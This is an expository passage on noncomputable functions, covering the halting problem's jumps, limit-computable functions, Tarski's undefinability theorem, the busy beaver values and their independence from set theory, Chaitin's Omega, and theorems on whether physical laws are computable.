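Programs that can consult an oracle for H have their own halting problem. Let H′(m, n) equal 1 if program m halts on input n when m can consult this oracle, and 0 otherwise. Logicians call H′ the jump of H. The proof that no program computes H still works if every program in it can consult an oracle for H, so no program with that oracle computes H′. We can repeat the construction to get H″, which no program computes even with an oracle for H′, and so on without end.

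Each jump corresponds to one more block of quantifiers. Post proved that a problem has both a Σ₂ and a Π₂ definition exactly when a program with an oracle for H can solve it. The same holds for Σ₃ and Π₃ with H′, and so on. Deciding whether a program halts on every input is exactly as hard as deciding H′.

The oracle that Turing imagined in 1939 was stronger than an oracle for H. It answered questions of the form "does this computable condition hold for infinitely many numbers?", which are at level Π₂. One such question is whether there are infinitely many twin primes.

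### Guesses that settle

A program can produce guesses about H that are eventually right, even though it cannot compute H. At stage t, it runs program m on input n for t steps. It outputs "yes" if m has halted by then, and "no" otherwise.

This example tracks the guesses for three programs. Two start from a number and repeatedly halve it if it is even, or triple it and add 1 if it is odd, until they reach 1. One starts from 6 and takes 8 steps, and the other starts from 27 and takes 111. The third program tests one odd number at each step and halts if it finds a perfect number, which equals the sum of its smaller divisors. Nobody knows whether any odd perfect numbers exist.

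| Stage | Start from 6 | Start from 27 | Search for an odd perfect number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | no | no |
| 10 | yes | no | no |
| 100 | yes | no | no |
| 200 | yes | yes | no |

At stage 100 the guess for 27 is still wrong. The guess for the third program may already be right, but the two guesses look the same. If there are no odd perfect numbers, the guess for the third program has been right since stage 0 and will never change, but we can never learn this from the guesses alone.

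No program can compute, for every pair, a stage after which the guess no longer changes. If one did, we could compute H by running the guessing procedure up to that stage.

In *Limiting recursion*, Gold studied procedures that produce an endless sequence of guesses, and counted a problem as solved if the guesses eventually stay the same and are correct. In *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, published in the same journal issue, Putnam (1965) let a machine "change its mind" any finite number of times. He noted that if we always trust its latest answer, we will make only finitely many mistakes, though we can never be sure that we have made the last one. A function is limit-computable if some program, given any input, produces guesses that eventually settle on the function's correct value.

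According to *Computing in the Limit (2013)*, an ordinary program can search for the smallest number that passes a test and stop when it finds one. Computing in the limit instead amounts to searching for the largest number that passes, given that only finitely many do.

Joseph Shoenfield proved in 1959 that the limit-computable functions are exactly those that a program can compute with an oracle for H, a result known as the limit lemma.

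To prove one direction, suppose that program P computes f with an oracle for H. At stage t, we run P on x for t steps, using the stage-t guesses for H to answer its oracle queries. The guess for f(x) is P's output, or 0 if P hasn't produced one yet. With the real oracle, P makes only finitely many queries before it outputs f(x). After some stage, all the programs in those queries that ever halt have halted, so the guesses for H answer these queries correctly. Once t is also large enough for P to finish, every guess for f(x) is correct.

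For the other direction, suppose that g(x, t) is the guess for f(x) at stage t, and that these guesses settle on f(x). For each t in turn, ask the oracle whether a search for a later guess that differs from g(x, t) would halt. The guesses settle, so the answer is eventually "no", and the current guess is then f(x).

Putnam reached the same class of problems by counting quantifiers. If the guesses about a yes-or-no question settle, the final guess is "yes" exactly when there is a stage after which every guess is "yes", which is a Σ₂ condition. It is also "yes" exactly when for every stage there is a later "yes", which is a Π₂ condition. Putnam also proved the converse, that every problem with both a Σ₂ and a Π₂ definition has guesses that settle.

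For H, the guess changes at most once, from "no" to "yes". Other questions need more changes. If we ask whether exactly one of the two programs that start from 6 and 27 halts, the guess is "no" at first, "yes" from stage 8, and "no" from stage 111. Putnam showed that we can put a fixed limit on the number of changes exactly when we can build the problem from Σ₁ problems using "and", "or" and "not".

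An oracle for H is not enough to decide whether a program halts on all inputs, so no guesses of this kind settle on the right answer for every program. A limit of such limits does give the right answer. Let g(m, k, t) be 1 if program m halts on every input from 0 to k within t steps, and 0 otherwise. With k fixed, as t grows without limit, the values settle on 1 if m halts on all of those inputs, and on 0 if it doesn't. As k then grows, these settled values stay at 1 if m halts on every input, and otherwise are 0 from some k onward. Criscuolo, Minicozzi and Trautteur (1975), in *Limiting Recursion and the Arithmetic Hierarchy*, proved that finitely many limits, starting from a simple kind of computable function, are enough to reach every function that a formula of arithmetic defines.

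Limit-computable relations on the natural numbers are also enough to satisfy any consistent first-order sentence that uses only relation symbols. *On the arithmetical complexity of models* recounts how David Hilbert and Paul Bernays's work of 1939 led to this result. Georg Kreisel and Mostowski found in 1953 that computable relations are not always enough, so a finite list of axioms can be consistent even though no computable structure satisfies it.

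### Functions that arithmetic cannot define

A counting argument shows that most functions cannot be defined in the language of arithmetic. Alfred Tarski proved that one of them is the function V that gives the truth value of each sentence of arithmetic. If all the sentences are numbered, V(n) is 1 if sentence n is true and 0 if it is false.

Suppose that some formula of arithmetic defined truth for the sentences of arithmetic. We could then write a formula F(x) that is true of x exactly when formula number x, with the numeral for x in place of its variable, is false. F itself has a number, say f. So F(f) would be true exactly when F(f) was false, which is impossible. The liar paradox ("this sentence is false") uses the same construction, but here the contradiction proves that the supposed formula doesn't exist.

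V is therefore above every level of the arithmetical hierarchy. For each level there is a formula that defines truth for the sentences at that level, but no single formula works for all levels. Second-order arithmetic, which adds variables for sets of natural numbers, can define V using the only set of sentences that obeys the usual rules for truth. One of these rules is that "A and B" is in the set exactly when A and B are both in it. But second-order arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences, for the same reason that first-order arithmetic cannot define V.

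*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) applies Tarski's theorem to Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir's framework for inductive logic. Their probability functions treat the facts of arithmetic as fixed, so true sentences of arithmetic have probability 1 and false ones 0. If a formula of arithmetic defined such a function, it could also be used to define arithmetical truth within arithmetic, which Tarski's theorem rules out. The probabilities of an ideal reasoner who is certain of every truth of arithmetic are therefore noncomputable, and no formula of arithmetic can define them, however many alternating quantifiers it has.

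Jules Richard's paradox of 1905 shows what goes wrong if we ignore this limit. Suppose all the English phrases that define a real number between 0 and 1 are listed by length, and alphabetically within each length. The phrase "the number whose nth digit is 1 if the nth digit of the nth number on the list is not 1, and 2 if it is" seems to define such a number, so it should be on the list, but the number differs from every number on the list.

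Richard's paradox treats "defines" as an ordinary English word with a fixed meaning. If we list the numbers defined in an exact language L, Richard's phrase defines a new number. But the phrase belongs to a richer language that can express "defines in L", so the number needn't be on the list.

Berry's paradox, about the smallest number that no short phrase describes, has the same source. But arithmetic can express the phrase without contradiction if we replace "describes" with a notion based on proof. *Boolos-style proofs of limitative theorems* defines such a notion, in which a formula names the number i in a theory if the theory proves that the formula is true of i and of nothing else.

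Berry's paradox can be turned into a proof that a theory is incomplete if the theory contains enough arithmetic, proves only truths, and has axioms that a program can recognise. A formula names a number if the theory proves that the formula is true of that number and nothing else. Only finitely many formulas have fewer than a million symbols, so there is a smallest number r that none of them names. The condition that x is the smallest such number can be written as a formula B(x), which itself has fewer than a million symbols if the notation for a million is economical. B is true of r and nothing else, but the theory can't prove this, because B would then name r. So B picks out one number, although the theory can't prove which number it is.

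### Does the definition of H have one meaning?

The formula for H contains "there exists a number s", so its meaning depends on what counts as a number. The usual axioms for the natural numbers, called Peano arithmetic, are basic rules for addition and multiplication plus a principle of induction. These axioms are true of the familiar numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, but also of other structures, called nonstandard models.

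To see why, suppose we add a new symbol c to the language and the axioms c > 0, c > 1, c > 2, and so on. Any proof uses only finitely many of these axioms, and some ordinary number is large enough to satisfy those. So no contradiction follows from all of them together. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a structure exists that satisfies them all, and in this structure c is larger than every ordinary number.

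In some nonstandard models, the formula gives the wrong values for H. Let z be a program that searches for a proof of 0 = 1 from the Peano axioms and halts if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, z never halts. But Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that the axioms can't prove this, so the sentence "z halts" is true in some model. In that model, the number that supposedly encodes z's run is larger than every ordinary number. The opposite error never occurs, because if a program really halts, an ordinary number encodes its run, and every model contains the ordinary numbers.

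Adding axioms does not remove the problem, because as long as the axioms are consistent and a program can recognise them, some program that never halts will still halt in one of their models.

Realists about arithmetic hold that the formula has one meaning anyway. On their view, we are talking about 0, 1, 2 and so on, and nothing else, and every program either halts or runs forever. They must then explain how we can mean these numbers rather than a nonstandard model. Defining the ordinary numbers as those we can reach from 0 in finitely many steps doesn't obviously help, because a sceptic can ask what fixes the meaning of "finitely many".

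Richard Dedekind proved in 1888 that if induction applies to every set of numbers, all structures that fit the axioms are the same except for the labels on their elements. The sceptic can reply that formal rules for "every set" have unintended models too. Realists can also appeal to Stanley Tennenbaum's 1959 proof that no program can compute addition in a countable nonstandard model of Peano arithmetic, however its elements are labelled with the ordinary numbers. Since we can add, we seem not to be using such a model. But "program" and "compute" again depend on the meaning of "finite".

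A better reply for realists is that the definitions of a program and of a computable function both use the word "finite". If "finite" has no determinate meaning, then "computable", "formula" and "proof" have none either. So nobody can use nonstandard models to reject H as indeterminate while accepting the notion of a computable function as perfectly clear. This reply does not explain how we come to understand "finite".

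Constructivists object to the definition of H for another reason. They hold that asserting "A or B" requires a method for finding out which is true. The definition gives H a value for every pair only if each program either halts or runs forever on each input, and no method determines which in every case. So a constructivist can understand "there exists a halting record s" and still deny that we have defined a function on all pairs. Constructivists can still accept the proof that no program decides halting, because it only derives a contradiction from the assumption that such a program exists.

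Some constructivists have nonetheless used noncomputable functions. *Demuth's path to randomness* (2014) discusses one of them, Osvald Demuth, who used oracles for H and its jumps. Strict members of the Russian constructivist school, who work only with functions that have algorithms, would have found this completely unacceptable. Demuth thought that such functions still had a constructive basis, because we can represent them as limits of computable functions, even if we cannot compute when the values settle. The limit lemma thus let him talk about H without assuming that it is already available to consult. But a strict constructivist would still not accept the claim that every sequence of these values settles, since no program can find the stage at which each one does.

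Finitists allow even less. In 1923 Thoralf Skolem developed much of elementary arithmetic without using "for all" or "there exists" over all numbers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he expressed general laws as formulas with free variables, such as x + y = y + x, whose instances we can check by replacing the variables with numerals and calculating. His system had no way to state that such a law has an exception without giving the exception.

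In a system of this kind, we can state that program m halts on input n after a given number of steps. We can also state that s does not encode a halting record, where s is a free variable, and we can sometimes prove this. But we can't define H by cases, because one of the cases asserts that some s exists without giving it. A finitist can still treat the formula for H as a string of symbols and check whether a given proof about it follows the rules.

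People can also accept that H is determinate but doubt descriptions that depend on more than the natural numbers. Let d be the function that outputs 1 on every input if the continuum hypothesis is true, and 0 on every input if it is false. The hypothesis states that every infinite set of real numbers is the same size as either the set of natural numbers or the set of all real numbers. The standard axioms of set theory, if consistent, neither prove nor refute it, and some realists about natural numbers doubt that the phrase "every set of real numbers" is precise enough to give it a truth value. If the hypothesis has one, d is a constant function and trivially computable. The description of d is therefore more open to doubt than that of H, although only H is noncomputable.

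## What has been proved about particular values of noncomputable functions

Any set of axioms that a program can recognise and that proves only truths leaves some facts about the halting function H unproved. To find out how much can be proved in practice, mathematicians have mostly studied a different noncomputable function, which takes a single number as input.

Tibor Radó introduced the busy beaver function in 1962 as a very simple example of a noncomputable function. BB(n) is the greatest number of steps that a Turing machine with n states and two symbols, 0 and 1, can take before halting when it starts on a tape of 0s. These machines write a symbol and move one square in the same step, and the final step, when a machine finds no rule to apply, also counts.

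There are only finitely many n-state machines, so BB(n) has a definite value. If we knew it, we could find out whether a given n-state machine halts on a blank tape by running it for BB(n) steps. A program that computed BB would therefore solve the halting problem for blank tapes, which is as hard as computing H because we can build any input into the machine.

### BB(1) and BB(2) by hand

The notation 1RB means "write 1, move right, go to state B". A machine with one state, A, starts by reading a 0. If it has no rule for reading a 0, it halts at step 1. If it has a rule, it moves to another 0, still in state A, and repeats this forever. So BB(1) = 1.

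One two-state machine has the rules 1RB when A reads 0, 1LB when A reads 1, and 1LA when B reads 0. It has no rule for B reading 1.

| Step | State and symbol | Rule | Written part of the tape afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A reads 0 | 1RB | 1 |
| 2 | B reads 0 | 1LA | 11 |
| 3 | A reads 1 | 1LB | 11 |
| 4 | B reads 0 | 1LA | 111 |
| 5 | A reads 0 | 1RB | 1111 |
| 6 | B reads 1 | none, so it halts | 1111 |

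This shows that BB(2) is at least 6. To show that it is exactly 6, we have to deal with every other two-state machine.

A machine that runs past step 1 has a rule for A reading 0. If that rule stays in A, the machine runs along the blank tape forever. So if the machine halts, the rule must lead to B, and we can assume that it moves right, since a machine and its mirror image run for equally long. B then reads a 0. If B has no rule for 0, the machine halts at step 2. If B's rule for 0 moves right, the machine reads only 0s and never halts.

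That leaves the machines whose rule for B reading 0 moves left. Each of the two rules can write 0 or 1, and the second can lead to A or B, which makes eight combinations. Three of them run forever without reading a 1. The other five read a 1 by step 4, and halt there if they have no rule for it. If they do have a rule, there are eight possibilities for it, which leaves 40 machines to check, each with one rule still missing. Of these, 29 run forever, because they end up either repeating a configuration or repeating the same moves further and further along the tape. The other 11 halt, five of them at step 6 and none later, so BB(2) = 6.

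### Why BB outgrows every computable function

Let f be any computable function from natural numbers to natural numbers, and let F(n) be the largest of f(0), f(1), …, f(n). F is also computable, and it never decreases.

For each n, build a machine that works in two stages:

1. It writes n 1s on the blank tape, using n states.
2. It doubles this number, computes F(2n), and then counts up to F(2n) before halting, taking more than F(2n) steps.

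The second stage needs the same number of states, k, for every n. The whole machine has n + k states and halts after more than F(2n) steps, so BB(n + k) > F(2n). Let m = n + k. If m is at least 2k, then 2n is at least m, so BB(m) > F(2n) ≥ F(m) ≥ f(m).

BB(n) is therefore larger than f(n) for all large enough n, so no program can compute even an upper bound on BB(n) for every n. BB is still limit-computable, because we can run all the n-state machines side by side and keep the length of the longest completed run so far as our guess.

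### The fifth value

Shen Lin and Radó proved that BB(3) = 21, and Allen Brady published a proof that BB(4) = 107 in 1983. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. A year later Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove it was the maximum. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proves that BB(5) = 47,176,870. The proof comes from bbchallenge, an online collaboration most of whose contributors have no academic affiliation.

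A five-state machine has ten possible situations, and for each one it can have any of 20 rules or none. This makes 21^10 machines, or about 16.7 trillion. The collaboration reduced this number by branching as in the proof for two states. They started with a machine that has no rules, ran it until it reached a situation without a rule, and made a new machine for each possible way of supplying one. This let them skip rules that a machine never reaches. They also counted machines as the same if they differed only in the names of their states. This left 181,385,789 machines.

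The machines that halt do so within 47,176,870 steps, which a modern computer can simulate easily. For those that run forever, the collaboration wrote deciders, programs that try to prove that a machine never halts. Almost all of the deciders look for a set of configurations that contains the starting configuration, contains no halting configuration, and has no step leading out of it. If such a set exists, the machine can never halt.

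For example, take this three-state machine:

| State | Reads 0 | Reads 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1LB | 1RA |
| B | 1RC | 1LB |
| C | no rule | 1RA |

It sweeps back and forth over a block of 1s, adding a 1 at each end. The sweeps get longer and longer, so watching for repetition won't work. Instead, consider all configurations in which the tape holds one unbroken block of 1s and the head is in one of these positions:

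- A is on a 1 or on the first 0 to the right of the block (the block may be empty).
- B is on a 1 or on the first 0 to the left of the block.
- C is on a 1.

When A reads a 1, it moves right and stays within the first case. When it reads the 0 to the right of the block, it writes a 1 and switches to B, which gives the second case. B moves left over the 1s, adds another 1 at the far end, then moves right and switches to C, which must read a 1. C then moves right and switches to A, which gives the first case again. The blank starting tape also belongs to the first case, with an empty block. C never reads a 0 in any of these configurations, so the machine never halts. The set includes configurations that the machine never visits, such as C in the middle of a long block, but the proof doesn't require the machine to visit them all.

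A decider has to find such a set automatically. The most successful method, which settled more than 99.87% of the five-state machines apart from simple loops, descends from a program that Georgi Georgiev published in 2003. It lists the short stretches of tape that might occur around the head, and extends the list until nothing new appears. In the example, one square on each side is enough. The machine always enters state B by moving left off a square where it has just written a 1, so when it moves right from B into C, it reads that 1. If the list includes a halting situation, the method has proved nothing, and the machine goes on to another decider.

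All the deciders failed on thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. One of them, Skelet #1, behaves chaotically for more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps before it settles into a repeating pattern. The formal proof for another, Skelet #17, is almost 7,000 lines long.

So much casework leaves room for mistakes. Brady had settled his last four-state machines by reading printouts until he was satisfied that none would stop. For five states, an anonymous contributor called mxdys wrote the whole argument in Coq, a program that checks formal proofs. The Coq proof includes the enumeration and the deciders, proves them correct, and runs them. A reader who trusts Coq needs to check only a 121-line file containing the definitions and the final statement. By July 2026, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), contributors had also translated the proof into Lean, another such program, which makes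 it less likely that a bug in Coq let an error through.

The proof establishes one value of a noncomputable function but gives no general method for finding the others. No finite collection of correct deciders can recognise every machine that runs forever, because H would then be computable.

### Six states

Simulating machines one step at a time stops being enough at six states. Write 10↑↑k for a tower of k tens, so that 10↑↑3 is 10^(10^10). In 2022 Pavel Kropitz found a six-state machine that halts after more than 10↑↑15 steps. Quanta Magazine (2025) points out that this number has more decimal digits than there are atoms in the universe. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* gives the best bound so far, which mxdys proved in June 2025:

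BB(6) > 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8.10

BB(6) is greater than the last of three towers of tens. The first tower is a little over eight tens high, and the height of each later tower is the value of the one before it. Researchers can prove such bounds by finding rules that summarise huge numbers of steps at once, then reasoning about the rules.

A lower bound needs only one machine that halts. Finding the exact value also requires showing that no other machine halts later, and a six-state machine called Antihydra makes this very hard. BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* shows that whether this machine halts depends on a simple calculation. The calculation starts with 8 and repeatedly multiplies by 3/2, rounding down. It also keeps a running total, adding 2 for each even number and subtracting 1 for each odd number. Antihydra halts if and only if the total ever reaches −1.

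| Number | 8 | 12 | 18 | 27 | 40 | 60 | 90 | 135 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 10 |

If even and odd numbers appeared at random with equal probability, the total would grow by 1/2 per number on average. The chance P(n) of ever falling from n to −1 would satisfy P(n) = ½P(n − 1) + ½P(n + 2), whose solution is P(n) = ((√5 − 1)/2)^(n+1). Researchers have followed the sequence for 2^38 numbers, and the total is now above 2^37. Under this model, the chance that Antihydra ever halts is less than 1 in 10^28,000,000,000.

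But the sequence isn't random, and nobody has proved that its even and odd numbers are balanced enough. Blanchard and colleagues note that bad probabilistic models can predict with certainty that a machine will halt when it provably never does. The question about Antihydra resembles the Collatz conjecture, according to which the halving-and-tripling programs described earlier reach 1 from every starting number. John Conway proved in 1972 that no program can answer all questions of a generalised Collatz kind. His theorem covers a whole family of questions, so it doesn't show that the Antihydra question is unanswerable, and somebody may find a proof.

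Until then, nobody can prove the exact value of BB(6). If we had a proof that BB(6) = b, we could in principle run Antihydra for b steps and learn whether it ever halts. Other six-state machines raise similar problems. Some of them probably halt, but only after too many steps for anyone to confirm it. According to BusyBeaverWiki, 1,303 machines were still unresolved on 30 October 2026, or 608 if equivalent machines are counted once.

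Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues (2026), in *At the Limits of Computability*, used an AI system to find exact arithmetical rules for eleven of the unresolved machines, with proofs checked by Lean. This restates eleven questions about machines as questions about arithmetic, without answering any of them.

### Machines that search for contradictions

Researchers came across Antihydra, but we can also design a machine for a chosen problem. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A 25-state machine tests the even numbers in turn and halts if it finds an exception, so a proof of the value of BB(25) would settle the conjecture in principle.

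Another machine, with 744 states, halts if and only if the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about the distribution of primes, is false. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the hypothesis, and according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, Lean's checker accepted it. If the proof is right, that machine never halts. This does not determine BB(744), which depends on every 744-state machine, including some whose behavior is harder to settle.

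Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, or ZF, is a standard set of axioms for mathematics. Suppose a machine M with n states goes through all the proofs in ZF and halts if it finds a proof of 0 = 1. If ZF is consistent, M runs forever. Now suppose that ZF could prove BB(n) = b for some number b:

1. M does not halt within b steps, and ZF can prove this by working through those steps.
2. From BB(n) = b, ZF could then conclude that M never halts.
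3. ZF could therefore prove that ZF is consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

So if ZF is consistent, it can't prove the value of BB(n). It can't prove any later value either, since we can add unused states to M.

Yedidia and Aaronson (2016), in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, gave the first explicit machine whose behaviour ZF can't settle. It had 7,910 states and relied on a result of Harvey Friedman's that has no published proof. Later machines search for a contradiction directly. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* lists how the record has fallen, including these steps:

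| States | Date | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| 7,910 | May 2016 | Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson |
| 748 | May 2016 | Stefan O'Rear |
| 643 | July 2024 | Rohan Ridenour |
| 432 | August 2025 | Andrew J. Wade |
| 254 | 13 October 2026 | Mira, with ChatGPT |
| 215 | 21 October 2026 | Vladimir Reshetnikov |

The 215-state machine comes with a formal proof in Rocq (formerly Coq). Since the proof of BB(5) can be carried out in ZF, the first value that ZF can't prove is somewhere from BB(6) to BB(215). Aaronson conjectured in 2020 that this first value is BB(20) or earlier. After the 2025 record for BB(6), he replied to a reader in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* that he should lower his own guess. His guess is an opinion about how complicated small machines can be, and nobody has proved it.

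If we add the axiom that ZF is consistent, we can immediately prove that M never halts, but there is also some n for which the stronger theory cannot prove the value of BB(n).

Any theory that proves only truths, and whose axioms a program can recognise, proves only finitely many values of BB. If such a theory proved infinitely many, then given any n, a program could search the theory's proofs for the value of BB(m) for some m ≥ n. BB never decreases, so BB(m) would be an upper bound on BB(n). But no program can compute such a bound for every n.

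### The halting probability

Gregory Chaitin defined a number whose digits are even harder to prove. Take a universal machine U that reads its program one bit at a time, and choose each bit by flipping a fair coin. Chaitin's Ω is the probability that U halts. U has to recognise the end of a program without a separate end marker, so no halting program can be the beginning of another. If |p| is the length of program p in bits, then:

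Ω = the sum of 1/2^|p| over all programs p that halt

For instance, if the only halting programs were 10, 110 and 1110, Ω would be 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 = 7/16. Bédard shows that such a sum can't exceed 1 by matching each program with the numbers between 0 and 1 whose binary digits begin with that program. The program 10 matches the interval from 1/2 to 3/4, which has length 1/4. Since no program is the beginning of another, the intervals don't overlap, so their lengths add up to at most 1.

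We can use the first n bits of Ω to compute which programs of up to n bits halt. We run all programs in parallel and add 1/2^|p| to a total whenever a program p halts. Eventually the total reaches the number given by the first n bits. If a program of up to n bits halted after that, it would add at least 1/2^n, which would make the total greater than Ω. So any program of up to n bits that is still running at that point will never halt.

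This also means that no program much shorter than n bits can print the first n bits of Ω. If one could, we could extend it with fixed instructions for finding every halting program of up to n bits, collecting their outputs, and printing a string that isn't among them. For large n the extended program would have fewer than n bits, so its output would be among those collected, which is a contradiction.

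Chaitin used this to show that a theory that proves only truths, and whose axioms a program can recognise, can prove the values of only finitely many bits of Ω. If such a theory could prove the first n bits for every n, a program containing the axioms and the number n could search for the proof and print those bits. Writing down n takes only about log n bits, so for large n the program would be much shorter than n bits, and no program that short can print the first n bits of Ω. The full theorem also covers bits scattered anywhere in Ω.

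In 2002 Cristian Calude, Michael Dinneen and Chi-Kou Shu nevertheless determined the first 64 bits of Ω for one universal machine. The bits begin 0000001000000100, which makes Ω about 0.0079. To calculate them, the researchers first had to work out which short programs halt, and then put an upper limit on how much the longer ones could add to Ω. They therefore couldn't use Ω to find out which programs halt.

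Their result depends on the choice of machine. Robert Solovay constructed another universal machine for which ZFC (ZF with the axiom of choice) can't prove the value of even the first bit of Ω, provided that ZFC proves no false statements about which programs halt.

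## Theorems about whether physical laws are computable

Radó and Chaitin defined BB and Ω with noncomputability in mind, whereas physicists choose their equations to fit experiments. We therefore have to examine each physical theory to find out whether it leads to noncomputable functions. There are theorems for and against computability, and they often address different questions, because people call several different claims the physical Church–Turing thesis.

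### Three versions of the physical thesis

In *Physical Computability Theses*, Copeland and Shagrir distinguish modest, bold and super-bold versions of the thesis that physical systems are computable. The modest version is that physical systems can compute only functions that Turing machines can compute. The bold version is that a Turing machine can simulate anything a physical system does, whether or not the system is computing. The super-bold version is that every question about a system's behaviour is computable, including whether it will ever do a certain thing.

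Suppose a fair coin is tossed forever. With probability one, no program prints the sequence of outcomes, so if simulating the coin means reproducing that sequence, the bold version is false in that world. The modest version still holds, because nobody can use the coin to look up the values of a noncomputable function. Piccinini (2011), in *The Physical Church-Turing Thesis*, defines physical computing so that a process counts only if a finite observer can use it to obtain the values of the function they want.

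We need some restriction like this because one physical process can be read as many different computations. *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (Wolpert and Korbel, 2025) points out that the computation depends on a decoding map, which translates physical states into inputs and outputs. Suppose a counter shows 1, 2, 3 and so on, and we decode the number n as "yes" if the nth pair of program and input halts, and as "no" otherwise. Decoded this way, the counter outputs every value of H. But we would have to know H already to read the answers, so the counter fails Piccinini's test.

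The answer can also vary between theories. In *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity*, Borsten and Kim (2026) treat the physical thesis as a separate claim for each physical theory. For example, classical general relativity allows spacetimes in which a computer runs forever while an observer waits a finite time, but they argue that quantum effects prevent anyone from exploiting this.

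### Gandy's theorem

Gandy's 1980 analysis of machines led to the best-known theorem in favour of computability. As Copeland and Shagrir explain in *Physical Computation*, he started from two physical assumptions: the parts of a device can't be smaller than some fixed size, and changes can't spread faster than light. Arrighi and Dowek (2011), in *The physical Church-Turing thesis and the principles of quantum theory*, restate his theorem for the whole of space. They look at the world at regular time steps and assume that:

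- The laws are the same everywhere.
- The laws are the same at all times.
- A region of finite size has only finitely many possible states.
- Influences travel at most a fixed distance in one time step.
- At the start, everything outside some finite region is in a resting state, and a resting region stays at rest unless there is activity nearby.

We can prove that such a world is computable by dividing space into cubes whose sides equal the distance that influences travel in one step. The next state of a cube depends only on the present states of that cube and the 26 around it. If each cube has two possible states, there are 2^27 = 134,217,728 cases, so the law is a table with that many rows. The same table works for every cube at every step. If all the activity starts inside a block L cubes wide, after k steps it is inside a block L + 2k cubes wide. A program given the starting state can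 therefore find the state after any number of steps with finitely many table lookups.

Arrighi and Dowek show that the proof needs all five assumptions. Their counterexamples, applied to H, are as follows:

| Assumption dropped | A world that reveals H |
|---|---|
| Same laws everywhere | The ith cube in a row flips its bit in one step exactly when the ith pair halts |
| Same laws at all times | Every cube flips its bit at step i exactly when the ith pair halts |
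| Finitely many states | A cube can hold any whole number, and one step turns i into an even number if the ith pair halts and an odd number if it doesn't |
| Limited speed | A bit at the end of a row of i 1s flips exactly when the ith pair halts |
| Activity confined at the start | The starting state spells out the digits of χ |

These worlds reveal H only because someone wrote H into their laws or starting states. So the examples aren't evidence that a world is likely to be noncomputable just because it violates one of the assumptions.

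Copeland and Shagrir think Gandy's conditions leave out some possible machines. They imagine two machines that write on a shared tape, one printing only 1s and the other only 0s. Each machine follows a computable rule, but the delays between its steps form a noncomputable sequence. With suitable delays, the tape shows a 1, then a 0 if the first program halts, then a 1, then a 0 if the second program halts, and so on. Arrighi and Dowek's version excludes this example because such delays would require either laws that vary across space or time, or a noncomputable starting state.

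Newtonian physics doesn't satisfy Gandy's conditions. It allows messengers that travel at any speed and rigid rods of any length. Gandy wrote, "I am sorry that Principle IV does not apply to machines obeying Newtonian mechanics." Newtonian physics also allows infinitely many states in a small space. *The principle of a finite density of information* (Arrighi and Dowek, 2023) gives the example of a caliper. In Newtonian physics, the distance between its jaws is a real number, so we could store an infinite sequence of bits by setting them exactly the right distance apart.

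### Quantum theory

Quantum theory also violates the assumption of finitely many states. A qubit, the simplest quantum system, can be in state |0⟩, in state |1⟩, or in any combination a|0⟩ + b|1⟩, where a and b are complex numbers, called amplitudes, with |a|² + |b|² = 1. It therefore has infinitely many possible states, although measuring it gives only 0, with probability |a|², or 1, with probability |b|².

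David Deutsch proposed in 1985 that a universal quantum computer can perfectly simulate every finite physical system, and wanted to treat this as a principle of physics. According to *The Dirac Quantum Automaton* (2012), a version of this principle implies that the density of information is finite and that interactions are local. These conditions are much like the ones Gandy assumed.

Quantum computers don't compute any functions that Turing machines can't. We can work out what they do by multiplying matrices with pen and paper, although this may take far longer.

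But Michael Nielsen pointed out in 1997 that the basic rules of quantum theory permit more than quantum computers can do. They require only that an isolated system's evolution be unitary, which means that it is linear and reversible and keeps the total probability at 1. One operation that meets these conditions acts on a whole number i and a bit b, and flips b exactly when the ith pair halts. It is reversible because doing it twice restores b. If this operation could be carried out, applying it once with b set to 0 would reveal whether the ith pair halts.

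Arrighi and Dowek rule out Nielsen's operation by adapting Gandy's assumptions. They require that any measurement of a finite region have finitely many possible results, rather than that the region have finitely many states. The states can then no longer all be listed in a table, but because the operation is linear, its effect on finitely many of them determines its effect on the rest. For example, if an operation turns |0⟩ into 0.6|0⟩ + 0.8|1⟩, and |1⟩ into 0.8|0⟩ − 0.6|1⟩, these four numbers determine what it does to every other state of the qubit.

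Arrighi and Dowek also restrict which numbers can be amplitudes. A program must be able to store and combine amplitudes exactly, so they allow only fractions and numbers that can be built from fractions and a finite set of numbers like √2. Without a limit like this, an operation could produce a qubit whose probability of giving 0 is noncomputable. Repeated measurements would then reveal that probability, as repeated flips reveal the bias of a coin.

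The states of two separate regions also may not determine the state of the pair, because the regions can be correlated. Arrighi and Dowek illustrate this with a world that has ordinary chance. Two distant cells each produce a random bit, and the bits are correlated exactly when the ith pair halts, where i is the distance between the cells. Each cell on its own looks like a fair coin at any distance, so the speed limit on influences doesn't exclude this world. But anyone could find the values of H by repeating the experiment often enough.

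A theorem by Arrighi, Vincent Nesme and Reinhard Werner solves this problem for unitary evolution. If influences travel at a limited speed, the evolution of the whole world consists of operations on small groups of neighbouring regions. Each operation is a finite matrix, so a program can compute the state of the world after any number of steps.

The most doubtful assumption is that measurements of a finite region have finitely many possible results. In standard quantum theory, even a single particle on a line violates it. Arrighi and Dowek ask whether it is compatible with modern physics, and whether we can divide space into cells without making some directions special. People often support the assumption with a limit derived by Jacob Bekenstein. But as Arrighi and Dowek note, that limit applies to the ratio of information to energy, so it makes the information in a region finite only if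 the energy there is also limited.

### A wave with a noncomputable height

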